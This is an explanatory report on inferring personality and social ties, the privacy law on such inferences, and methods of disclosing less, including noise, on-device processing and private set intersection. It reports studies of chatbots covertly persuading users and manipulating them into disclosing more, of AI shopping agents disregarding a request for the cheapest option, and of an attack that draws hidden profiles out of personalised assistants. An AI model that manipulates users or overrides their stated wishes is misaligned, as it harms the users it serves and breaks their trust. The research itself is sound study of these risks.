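In most experiments with language models, researchers pay people to read a message or discuss a chosen topic, which can greatly exaggerate the technology's effect in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

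A single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation moved opinions by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1.

The covert chatbot had information on what each person thought, but it could rarely use it. Basic income came up in conversation for only 60% of the group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. A more detailed personality profile would not have solved that problem. Advertisers face it less because they can pay to show people a message.

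### Messages that seem to come from a friend

Knowing who someone's friends are can help an attacker much more than knowing their personality. In a 2007 paper, Tom Jagatic and colleagues at Indiana University reported an experiment on phishing, the use of fake messages to obtain passwords. They identified students' friends from public social network pages, then emailed students a link to a page that asked for their university password. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of the students entered it, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger at the university.

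Using a friend's name made the deception 4.5 times as successful, whereas matching the beauty ads to personality made purchases about 1.5 times as likely. The email experiment is old, and students may now be warier of such messages. It also didn't compare messages from best friends with messages from acquaintances, so it doesn't show whether estimating closeness would make the deception more successful.

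Errors matter less here than they do for personality. If a wrongly guessed friend is no more convincing than a stranger, an attacker who guesses correctly with probability p succeeds with probability

0.72p + 0.16(1 − p)

An attacker who guessed correctly only half the time would still succeed with 44% of targets. Attackers often don't need to guess, because friend lists may be public and many apps can read a phone's contacts.

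### Getting people to disclose more

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 84 people and found that some ways of talking led participants to disclose considerably more personal information. Participants did not notice the manipulation, and they rated the chatbots that drew out more information as more empathetic and trustworthy.

Personalisation may affect disclosure even when it isn't meant to extract information. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some of the AIs remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and some had no personal information. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but personalisation did change their attitudes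 and behaviour around sharing information.

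## Recorded cases and legal rulings on inferred traits

The best-known use of inferred personality outside research is the work of Cambridge Analytica, which belonged to the British group SCL and sold voter profiling to US political campaigns. Its executives had learned that University of Cambridge researchers could estimate the Big Five personality traits from Facebook Likes, and wanted the same estimates for American voters.

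### How a quiz reached people who never took it

In 2014 SCL made a contract with a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university who already had an app on Facebook. This mattered because Facebook had just announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data about users' friends, but, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains, it gave existing apps another year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), sets out how the scheme worked:

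1. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app download their Facebook data, including their Likes.
2. Kogan used the answers and the Likes to train a model that could estimate personality from Likes alone.
3. The app also collected the names, birth dates, cities and Likes of the participants' friends. The model scored these friends too, although they had answered no questions.
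4. Kogan's company matched the scores to US voter records and sent the results to SCL.

The app had 250,000 to 270,000 American users, and it collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends. More than 99% of the people affected had therefore never taken the quiz. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected worldwide, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), repeated that figure in its final letter to Parliament in October 2020. In the UK, about 1,000 people used the app, but it collected data about at least a million.

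The users had agreed to share their data, but the app misled them about what it would collect. After about half of the first participants refused to give the app access to their Facebook accounts, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile. In December 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users. The company, by then bankrupt, had not responded to the complaint.

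| Who | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 billion penalty in the US | Settled allegations that it had violated a 2012 privacy order |
| Facebook | £500,000 penalty in the UK | Breaches of data protection law |
| SCL Elections | £18,000 fine | Ignored an ICO enforcement notice |
| Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive | Seven-year ban from acting as a company director in the UK | Conduct at SCL companies |
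| Cambridge Analytica | Order to delete the data and anything developed from it | Deceived users |

Kogan and Nix also settled with the FTC. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* describes the deletion order, which covered material derived from the data as well as the data itself. This mattered because deleting the Likes alone would have left the personality scores in place. But the order came more than four years after Kogan handed over the data, and the FTC warned in its complaint that other people or organisations still had copies of the data or models based on them.

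None of these penalties was for estimating someone's personality. The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica concerned false statements to users, including a false claim that the company belonged to a transatlantic privacy scheme. The case would have been much weaker if the company had told quiz-takers the truth, but the quiz-takers' friends would have been no better protected.

### What the case shows about votes

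There is good evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data, but no proof that it changed how anyone voted. The ICO reviewed 700 terabytes of material and found that the company mostly used standard, freely available software. It thought the models' predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained them. Some of the company's staff doubted the results and worried about what its leaders were saying in public. The company also seems to have exaggerated when it claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

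The ICO suspected that some of the data, or models based on them, were used in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not determine which data were used in any particular part of a campaign. It ruled out their use in the Brexit referendum because the data Kogan gave SCL covered only registered US voters.

The record has gaps because several senior figures refused to be interviewed and some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope. At a later House of Commons hearing, an MP quoted a US Senate committee's statement that it had been unable to get the company's internal communications. The head of the ICO replied that the Senate committee had never asked her office for the evidence.

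An effect on votes is therefore unproven. Experiments on tailored political messages mostly find small effects or none, so there is little reason to assume a large one. Regulators did establish two harms: tens of millions of people lost control of their data, and a company held a file linking voters' names and addresses to guesses about their personalities.

### Hiring, insurance, lending and policing

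Cases where an inferred trait determined a decision about a particular person are harder to document, because applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down. Some of the clearest examples became public before any finding of harm, or without one.

- **Insurance.** In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer discounts to first-time drivers whose Facebook posts suggested that they were conscientious. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch because its rules did not allow companies to use its data in this way.
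- **Hiring.** In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant alleged that software had scored his recorded video interview for traits such as conscientiousness and integrity, in breach of a Massachusetts law against lie detector tests. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, but did not decide whether the allegation was true.
- **Lending.** The Oxford Internet Institute's 2018 summary of *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* reports that third parties had used Facebook data to decide who was eligible for loans.
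- **Policing.** In 2013 police in Chicago began ranking people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, at first based on whether they had been arrested alongside people who were later killed. An evaluation by the RAND Corporation found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The Chicago list used a crude measure of ties and did not assess personality, but it is the only one of these examples in which researchers measured what happened to the people affected. Regulators are even less likely to hear about private uses, such as an abusive partner running someone's messages through a chatbot, so a shortage of enforcement cases would be weak evidence of how often this happens.

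### How European law treats an inference

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and it defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, interests or reliability. Using software to estimate extraversion from someone's messages fits this definition. It is legal if the company has a ground the law accepts, such as consent, and tells people what it is doing.

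Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not personality or relationship closeness. A company may therefore need to know whether an ordinary fact counts as sensitive when someone could infer a sensitive one from it.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that data which reveal sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction, get the same protection as data that state it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but publishing a declaration in which a man names another man as his partner in effect discloses his sexual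 orientation.

The court also applied the principle of data minimisation, suggesting that the commission could publish the partner's business interests under a general label such as "spouse, cohabitee or partner". This would still expose conflicts of interest without revealing who the partner was. Partners had a separate claim to protection because they were not the officials whose honesty the law was meant to check.

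In the Lithuanian case the deduction was almost certain, whereas most trait inferences are only probable. In 2024 the court went further in C-21/23, a case about online pharmacies, and held that a customer's orders are health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer. Neither ruling settles whether a neuroticism score's correlation with depression makes it health data. The argument that it does is stronger if a company uses the score to find depressed people than if it uses the score to choose a chatbot's tone.

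A recent Norwegian case illustrates the wide reading. Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, had handled automated auctions for advertising space in the gay dating app Grindr. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Norwegian regulator decided that the mere fact that someone uses Grindr is data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on invalid consent obtained by Grindr, and the regulator held that each company must check for itself that consent is valid. The privacy group noyb and the Norwegian Consumer Council had filed the complaint more than six years before the decision. In *Privacy win* (2026), noyb calls the decision a valuable precedent.

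### Limits on combining data, and bans on some uses

A company can also learn more by combining data from several sources than from any one of them. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice considered Meta's use of data from Facebook and from other websites and apps to target advertising. It ruled that data minimisation forbids a company from targeting advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it holds "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data".

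The court did not say how long a company may keep such data or which types it may combine. A company might comply if it estimated personality from two years of Likes, but not if it used everything it had ever collected. Maximilian Schrems, the privacy campaigner who brought the case, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation to personalise ads.

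The EU's AI Act names personality in two bans, which have applied since February 2025. The first covers social scoring, which means evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The second forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

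Both bans target how someone uses an estimate, so a company that scores its users' personalities to recommend films breaches neither. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act that keep its main provisions, according to the Parliament's announcement *AI Act* (2026).

Changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. An advertising company might then have argued that a personality score attached to a device number was not personal data in its hands. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments rejected this change in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. They also supported new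 provisions on using sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards.

The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then, and noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for *Ranking* (2026). In a mid-November article for netzpolitik.org, Turki still described the changes as planned. The existing GDPR rules therefore still apply in early December 2026. Turki also reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

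### California's explicit rule

Several US states followed the EU in passing laws to give people control over their data (Holder, 2022). California addressed inferences more directly than the EU did. Its Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, defined personal information to include inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", attitudes, intelligence and abilities, among other things. A Big Five personality profile fits this definition.

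In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the formula behind a score. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so someone might be able to see their neuroticism score but not have it deleted.

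### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people some control over the data used in an analysis but very little over the resulting inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. The GDPR lets people see, correct, delete and move their data, and object to its use. They say these rights are much weaker in practice for inferences, partly because companies can invoke trade secrets against them.

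The Court of Justice has held that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate. In a 2014 case about residence permits, it decided that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data. In a 2017 case, it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data, but the right to correct them did not let the candidate reopen the marking. People who want to challenge an assessment have to rely on the laws for the relevant field, such as employment law.

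Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but play a part in important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
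- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences that they considered unreasonable.

The last requirement would be a serious obstacle to personality profiling because estimates from ordinary posts are often wrong about individuals. Accuracy alone would not be enough: even an employer with near-perfect neuroticism scores would still have to explain why it should judge applicants by their anxiety.

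Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, argue that people can already use the GDPR's right to rectification to challenge inaccurate inferences. Proving that an inference is wrong can be difficult, however. Someone can show that a recorded birth date is wrong, but no document proves how extraverted they are, and a prediction about next year cannot be checked until then. Custers and Vrabec, in *Tell me something new*, find it unclear how far people's rights extend to inferred data and profiles.

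The Court of Justice has also narrowed the gap since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an explanation of how the software used their data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must let a regulator or court weigh that secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. These rulings help rejected borrowers much more than people whose inferred personality only affects which ads they see.

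Some philosophers object to privacy protection for inferred traits. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* sets out an "Inference Principle", under which a person who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever others infer from it. This is plausible for obvious conclusions, since someone who posts photos of their wedding can hardly complain when people infer that they are married. It is much less plausible for personality estimates, because giving up a right normally requires some idea of what one is giving up, and hardly anyone can foresee what a model will conclude from their Likes.

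Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge the more practical problem that the right they propose would have to coexist with intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Checking every inference in advance would also be expensive, which is presumably why they limit the right to high-risk inferences.

### An app that keeps only the score

An app that estimates a player's extraversion from ten word choices, then deletes the choices and keeps only the score in the player's account, is still subject to the GDPR. The score is personal data, as the choices were while the app held them, and the estimate is profiling. The company therefore needs a legal ground and has to tell players that it is estimating their personality. Presenting the app as a simple game would break the rules, however little data it collected.

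Data minimisation favours this app over one that reads years of messages, but it also requires data to be adequate for the purpose. If ten choices can't give a reasonable estimate of extraversion, the company has collected too little data to justify keeping a score.

The words a player picks from a list might reveal special category data, even though extraversion is not itself such data. Picking "mosque" or "chemotherapy" may reveal the player's religion or an illness, and under the reasoning in C-184/20 those choices could count as sensitive for as long as the app holds them. The company can largely avoid this by leaving such words off the list.

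What the company then does with the score makes the most difference.

| Use of the score | Main European rule |
|---|---|
| Suggesting other players to talk to | The company needs a legal ground and must inform players |
| Choosing ads | Players can object at any time, and the company cannot combine the score with unlimited other data |
| Rejecting job applicants automatically | The GDPR forbids this, with narrow exceptions and a right to human review |
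| Predicting crimes from personality alone | The AI Act forbids this if the software counts as an AI system |

Deleting the choices prevents anyone from mining them later for other traits, but it also makes the score harder to dispute. A player who requests their data will receive a single number, without the words that produced it. The company could reduce this problem by showing players their choices and explaining the score before deleting them. It could also provide the evidence of reliability that Wachter and Mittelstadt demand, without keeping anyone's choices, by testing the app on volunteers who also fill in a personality questionnaire.

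## What mathematics says about disclosing less

An app that deletes a player's ten word choices and keeps only an extraversion score still holds information about how extraverted the player is. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can measure that information. It also helps separate the risks that a low-disclosure method can reduce from those it cannot.

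### How much an estimate reveals

The unit of information is the bit, which is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a trait and an estimate of it are jointly normal, with a correlation of r, the estimate carries this many bits about the trait:

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

Before a company has an estimate, it knows only that people's scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate that has a correlation of r with the true scores leaves a variance of 1 − r², so the standard deviation shrinks to √(1 − r²). This is a standard property of normal distributions, and *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) uses it to predict facts that people have not disclosed. Each halving of the standard deviation counts as one bit of information.

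| Correlation | Bits about the trait | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Facebook posts) | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 0.44 (a chatbot told to assess personality) | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.49 |

These are very small amounts of data. Ten answers on a five-point scale can hold up to 23 bits, so even a short questionnaire can carry a lot of information about other things.

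Processing data cannot add information about a trait, a rule known as the data processing inequality. If software converts someone's messages into a list of numbers and then converts the numbers into a score, each step uses only the output of the previous one, so the score cannot carry more information about the trait than the messages did. A better model, or training on other people's data, may help extract more of that information, but neither can add to what the messages contain about this person.

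A company whose estimate of a trait correlates at 0.8 with it must have received at least 0.74 bits of information about that trait, whether from ten word choices or ten years of messages. Clever questions, redaction and encryption cannot lower this minimum, so a user cannot give the company a good estimate without disclosing the trait to it.

A low-disclosure method can still reduce what else the company can infer, how easily it can identify the user, how much text it keeps and how many other parties learn the result. For example, suppose neuroticism has a correlation of 0.5 with a measure of depression, and a company's score has a correlation of 0.44 with neuroticism. If the score is related to depression only through neuroticism, its correlation with depression is 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22, so it gives less than 0.04 bit of information about depression. But the messages used to compute the score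 might include "I started antidepressants in March". If the company deletes the messages and keeps only the score, it keeps only that weak evidence of depression.

Bits are a poor measure of how identifiable someone is. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, give the example of learning a web searcher's gender, which provides one bit of information by halving the number of people the searcher could be. That bit hardly matters when there are a billion candidates, but it identifies the searcher when there are only two. Krause and Horvitz therefore measure the risk by how often someone who always guesses the most likely person would be right.

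### Choosing the smallest useful set of facts

Each further fact about a person usually helps less than the one before, because it partly repeats what the others have already revealed. Suppose each of k questions has a correlation of c with a trait, and the errors in the answers are unrelated to each other. Together, the answers carry

½ log₂(1 + k·c² / (1 − c²))

bits about the trait. If c is 0.3, the first ten questions provide 0.50 bit and the next ten add only 0.29.

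Krause and Horvitz found the same pattern in 247,684 web searches by 9,523 volunteers. They measured how much 31 facts about the users and their searches, such as age group and whether someone had searched for the same thing before, helped predict which site a person would choose. The benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 facts, while the risk of identification rose slowly at first and then faster.

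They also surveyed people about how sensitive each fact was and used the answers to balance benefit against privacy. The resulting seven facts provided about 1.4 bits of information, nearly three-quarters of the maximum. Their software selected occupation first but later dropped it, because people considered it fairly sensitive and the other facts had made it less useful.

Checking every possible set is impractical, since 31 facts can form more than two billion sets. A simpler method is to keep adding whichever fact helps most. In *Structured Personalization*, Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2025) tested this method on 5,000 artificial problems and found that it achieved 99.6% of the best possible benefit on average.

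The method also handles facts that make sense only together. For example, an AI assistant may need a description of "Project Apollo" before it can use the fact that someone led it. But the method's limits on sensitive categories count only the facts it chooses directly. If the description of Project Apollo names a client, the method can disclose that name even when the user has set the limit for client names to zero.

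The facts a system needs can also differ from person to person. Tran and Fioretto illustrate this with a lender that calculates

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

and approves a loan if the result is at least zero. Each value lies between −1 and 1, and the lender already knows the applicant's job. An applicant with a job value of 1 will be approved whatever the other values are, so the lender has no reason to ask for them. Another applicant has a job value of −0.9 and discloses a location value of 1. No income could now raise the result to zero, so this applicant can keep their income private.

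Their algorithm asks for one fact at a time, choosing the one likely to leave the least doubt about the decision. In tests, some people could disclose as little as 10% of their information without making the decisions less accurate. This is encouraging for yes-or-no decisions, but a precise personality score would usually require more facts, because the remaining facts can still change a score when they can no longer change a decision.

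The algorithm also uses disclosed information to help predict what people have withheld. Such predictions can defeat data minimisation. According to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), AI shopping agents could infer users' wealth from related details even after the researchers removed income from the data. When users asked for the cheapest option, the agents recommended one that cost $208 more, reasoning that the users could afford it.

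How much personal information a system needs also depends on how capable it is. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of a prompt that still got a good answer. In everyday prompts, they could remove 85.7% of the personal details for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for the smallest model they tested. The search shows how much could be removed, but it doesn't protect users, because it needs the model's answer to the full prompt for comparison. Models asked to predict which details were necessary tended to keep too many.

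### Adding noise to the answers

Another approach is to deliberately make each answer unreliable. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 people whether they feel close to a colleague. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each person therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This is a form of randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects.

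If 30% of the people really are close to a colleague, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. The employer can work backwards with the formula

estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − 0.25) / 0.5

which turns 40% back into 30%.

The estimate has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) / 0.5, or about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone told the truth. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) gives a formula for the error from the coin tosses alone, which comes to 2.7 points here. The rest is ordinary sampling error. The employer would need about 4.6 times as many people to match the precision of truthful answers.

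The employer learns much less about any one person. Of the 400 expected "yes" answers, 225 come from people who are close to a colleague and 175 from people who aren't, so a "yes" is true only 56% of the time. Each answer gives the employer about 0.16 bit of information, compared with 0.88 bit for an answer known to be truthful. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) points out that this protection holds even if the employer knows who gave each answer. Google's Chrome browser has used a version of the technique to detect security problems.

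Randomised response satisfies a standard called local differential privacy. Under this standard, people add noise to their data before releasing it, so they don't have to trust whoever collects it (*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, 2024). The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε. Changing a person's true answer can change the probability of any given reply by a factor of at most e^ε.

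In this example the factor is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, as *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) also calculates. One reply can therefore at most triple the odds that someone is close to a colleague. A "yes" raises them from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%, as above.

The protection weakens as people answer more questions, because the values of ε add up. Over ten answers, ε totals about 11, and the factor grows from 3 to 59,049. If the employer asked the same question ten times and people tossed new coins each time, a person's more common reply would be true about 95% of the time, with ties broken at random. To keep the total for ten answers at ln 3, people would have to tell the truth only 53% of the time, so each answer would be little better than a coin toss.

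People who are asked the same question repeatedly can avoid this problem by tossing the coins once and repeating their first reply. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes a similar difference between reusing one noisy profile of a user and generating a new one each time.

*Profile-DP* (2026) applies local differential privacy to the profiles that AI models use to personalise their answers. Users mark each item as shared or withheld, and the system limits how much more the released profile reveals about the withheld items than the shared items already do. If someone's job and city suggest their income, adding noise to the income will not prevent that inference. Local differential privacy also does not cover what friends disclose about a person when they answer questions themselves.

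Noise distorts statistics less than matches between individuals. Across 1,000 answers, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but a match between two people depends on their answers alone. In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) studied how to suggest friends based on shared contacts without revealing whether any two other people were connected. The service could still see the whole network, which made the task easier than under local differential privacy.

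On a sample of the Twitter network with ε set to 1, 98% of people got suggestions that were on average less than 1% as useful as the best one. The researchers proved that, for 95% of people, no method with this much protection could give suggestions even 3% as useful as the best. Their method did better in a smaller network of Wikipedia users, but 45% of people still got suggestions less than 10% as useful as the best.

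### Keeping the data on the device

Software can also use exact data without sending it to a company. If a phone calculates an extraversion score and uses it only to rearrange what its owner sees, the company need not learn anything about the trait. Krause and Horvitz discuss this approach for web search, where a user's computer can reorder the results using a profile stored only there. They point out that users then depend on the computer's security and cannot easily move their profiles to another one.

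When a task requires an outside service, a local filter can limit what that service receives. *Minim* (2026) describes such a filter for AI agents that use websites. On 662 tasks, the filter passed on about 95% of the information the tasks required and leaked 10% as much as sharing everything would.

A profile can leak even if no outsider sees it, because it influences what the software does. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf. An outsider might ask such an assistant to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the assistant suggests vegetarian places, the outsider can repeat the request to check whether that was a coincidence, then ask it to arrange catering. Another vegetarian choice would be fairly good evidence that the user's profile records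 a vegetarian diet.

Li and colleagues automated this attack and, by their measure, recovered more than six times as much information as the best earlier attack. Defences that changed only the assistant's responses still leaked a lot of information. Stricter controls across a series of requests reduced the leakage but made the assistant less useful for personalised tasks. This trade-off is difficult because a choice that depends on someone's profile necessarily carries some information about that profile.

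### Private comparisons between two devices

An estimate of compatibility may need data from two people. Private set intersection lets their devices find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, Ana's phone scrambles each item on her list with a secret key and sends the scrambled list to Ben's phone, which scrambles it again with its own key and sends it back. The phones do the same with Ben's list. The order of the two keys doesn't matter, so an item on both lists ends up looking the same, and neither phone can read the other person's remaining items. If each phone shuffles the other's list before returning it, the two people learn only how many items they share.

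Gasti and Rasmussen designed a way to match people for dating, friendship or jobs in which the server only relays messages and does not learn people's preferences.

Encryption does not hide what the result reveals. Suppose two people secretly enter whether they want to go on a date, and their phones reveal only whether both said yes. Anyone who says yes learns the other person's answer, because the result then depends only on that answer. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual security guarantee is only that participants learn nothing beyond the result and what it implies.

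People can also learn more by choosing their inputs. If two players privately compare the words they picked from a list of 20, a cheating player can submit all 20, and the overlap will be everything the other player picked. If the phones reveal only the number of matches, the cheater can submit one word at a time and learn the same thing in 20 runs. *Message in a Sealed Bottle* (2012) criticises intersection-based matching for letting users learn their overlap with anyone, however little they have in common.

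An attacker can work faster by testing names in groups. If none or all of the names in a group match, the attacker knows whether each one is on the other list. Otherwise, the attacker can split the group and try again. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of this kind of leak. In a contact-tracing scenario, its best attack identified an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, partly by starting with the tokens most likely to be on the list.

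Private set union is designed to give two parties a combined list without showing which items were on both of their lists. Raguso and colleagues show that an attacker can find the shared items by running it twice. The attacker splits a list of names in half and submits only the first half. Any name from the second half that appears in the combined list must have come from the other party. The attacker then submits only the second half to learn which names in the first half the other party also has.

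Limiting the number of runs helps, but some attacks need only one. Raguso and colleagues describe three such attacks on a Meta matching system that reveals extra information to save computing time. Another defence is to add noise, as in *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021), where both parties add fictitious records to their lists so that the size of the overlap satisfies differential privacy. In *AnonPSI* (2023), Jiang, Du and Yan found that noise made their attacks less effective, but that repeated runs weakened the protection.

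The noise can also make the comparison unreliable for people with only a few friends in common. With the usual method and ε set to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 friends, so someone who shares four friends with Ana could easily appear to share fewer than someone who shares two.

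## Tests of short and adaptive questionnaires

The simplest low-disclosure method is to ask people openly about only the target trait. A short questionnaire does this with a few fixed questions, while an adaptive one chooses each question based on the answers so far and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

### Ten questions about personality

The NEO PI-R, one of the most thorough Big Five questionnaires, has 240 items and takes about 45 minutes. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items and takes about five minutes. The BFI-10 uses ten items from that inventory and takes about one minute.

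Beatrice Rammstedt and Oliver John, who introduced the BFI-10 in 2007, found an average correlation of 0.83 between its scores and those of the full inventory. When people retook it six to eight weeks later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.75. The 0.83 figure is somewhat inflated because the ten items also count towards the full score, so a careless answer to one of them shifts both scores in the same direction.

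*A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003) introduced the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which has its own wording and uses two items for each trait, one for each end of the scale. For extraversion, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they see themselves as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and as "reserved, quiet". The researchers gave the TIPI and the 44-item inventory to 1,813 students, and 180 of them took the TIPI again six weeks later. A separate group of 114 students took the 44-item inventory twice, two weeks apart.

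| Trait | TIPI with 44-item inventory | TIPI, repeated after six weeks | 44-item inventory, repeated after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Agreeableness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

If the scores are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.77 means that the two questionnaires place a student on the same side of the median about 78% of the time. When students retake the 44-item inventory two weeks later, they land on the same side about 80% of the time. Two other long questionnaires, with 60 and 100 items, also had an average correlation of 0.77 with the 44-item inventory.

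These comparisons slightly favour the TIPI because some of its adjectives come from the 44-item inventory. A stricter test compared students' TIPI scores with their results on the 240-item questionnaire six weeks later. The correlations ranged from 0.56 for openness to 0.68 for conscientiousness.

Even those are far higher than the 0.3 that untrained language models typically achieve with Facebook posts. But part of the gap exists because both questionnaires rely on self-ratings. Someone who wrongly believes they are very organised will say so on both, while their posts may give a different impression.

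Ratings by other people avoid this problem, and by this measure short questionnaires seem to lose more accuracy. Gosling and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk for 15 minutes and then rate each other. The average correlation between self-ratings and the strangers' ratings was 0.35 with the 44-item inventory and 0.26 with a five-item predecessor of the TIPI. Only 59 people took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

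Short questionnaires also lose detail. The 240-item questionnaire gives six scores within each trait, whereas two items cannot show whether someone is anxious, moody or both. The two TIPI items for a trait often correlate only weakly because Gosling and colleagues chose items that cover different sides of it. They therefore recommend judging the TIPI's reliability by giving it to the same people again rather than by how well its items agree. The same may be true of the BFI-10, so the low reliability figures from the interview studies may make its scores look noisier than they are.

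With so few items, the wording of each one matters a lot. In a pilot study, Gosling and colleagues asked people to rate how "conscientious" they were. The answers correlated at only 0.22 with scores on the longer conscientiousness scale, apparently because many people did not know what psychologists mean by the word. The wording "dependable, self-disciplined" worked much better.

A short questionnaire that agrees with a long one may still predict behaviour less well. *Are small measures big problems?* (2022), a meta-analysis of brief Big Five questionnaires in business research, found that their items generally agreed with each other about as well as those of long questionnaires. But several of the brief questionnaires' correlations with outcomes fell outside the range that earlier meta-analyses had found for long ones, so an employer can't assume that any ten-item test will predict job performance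 adequately.

### One question about closeness

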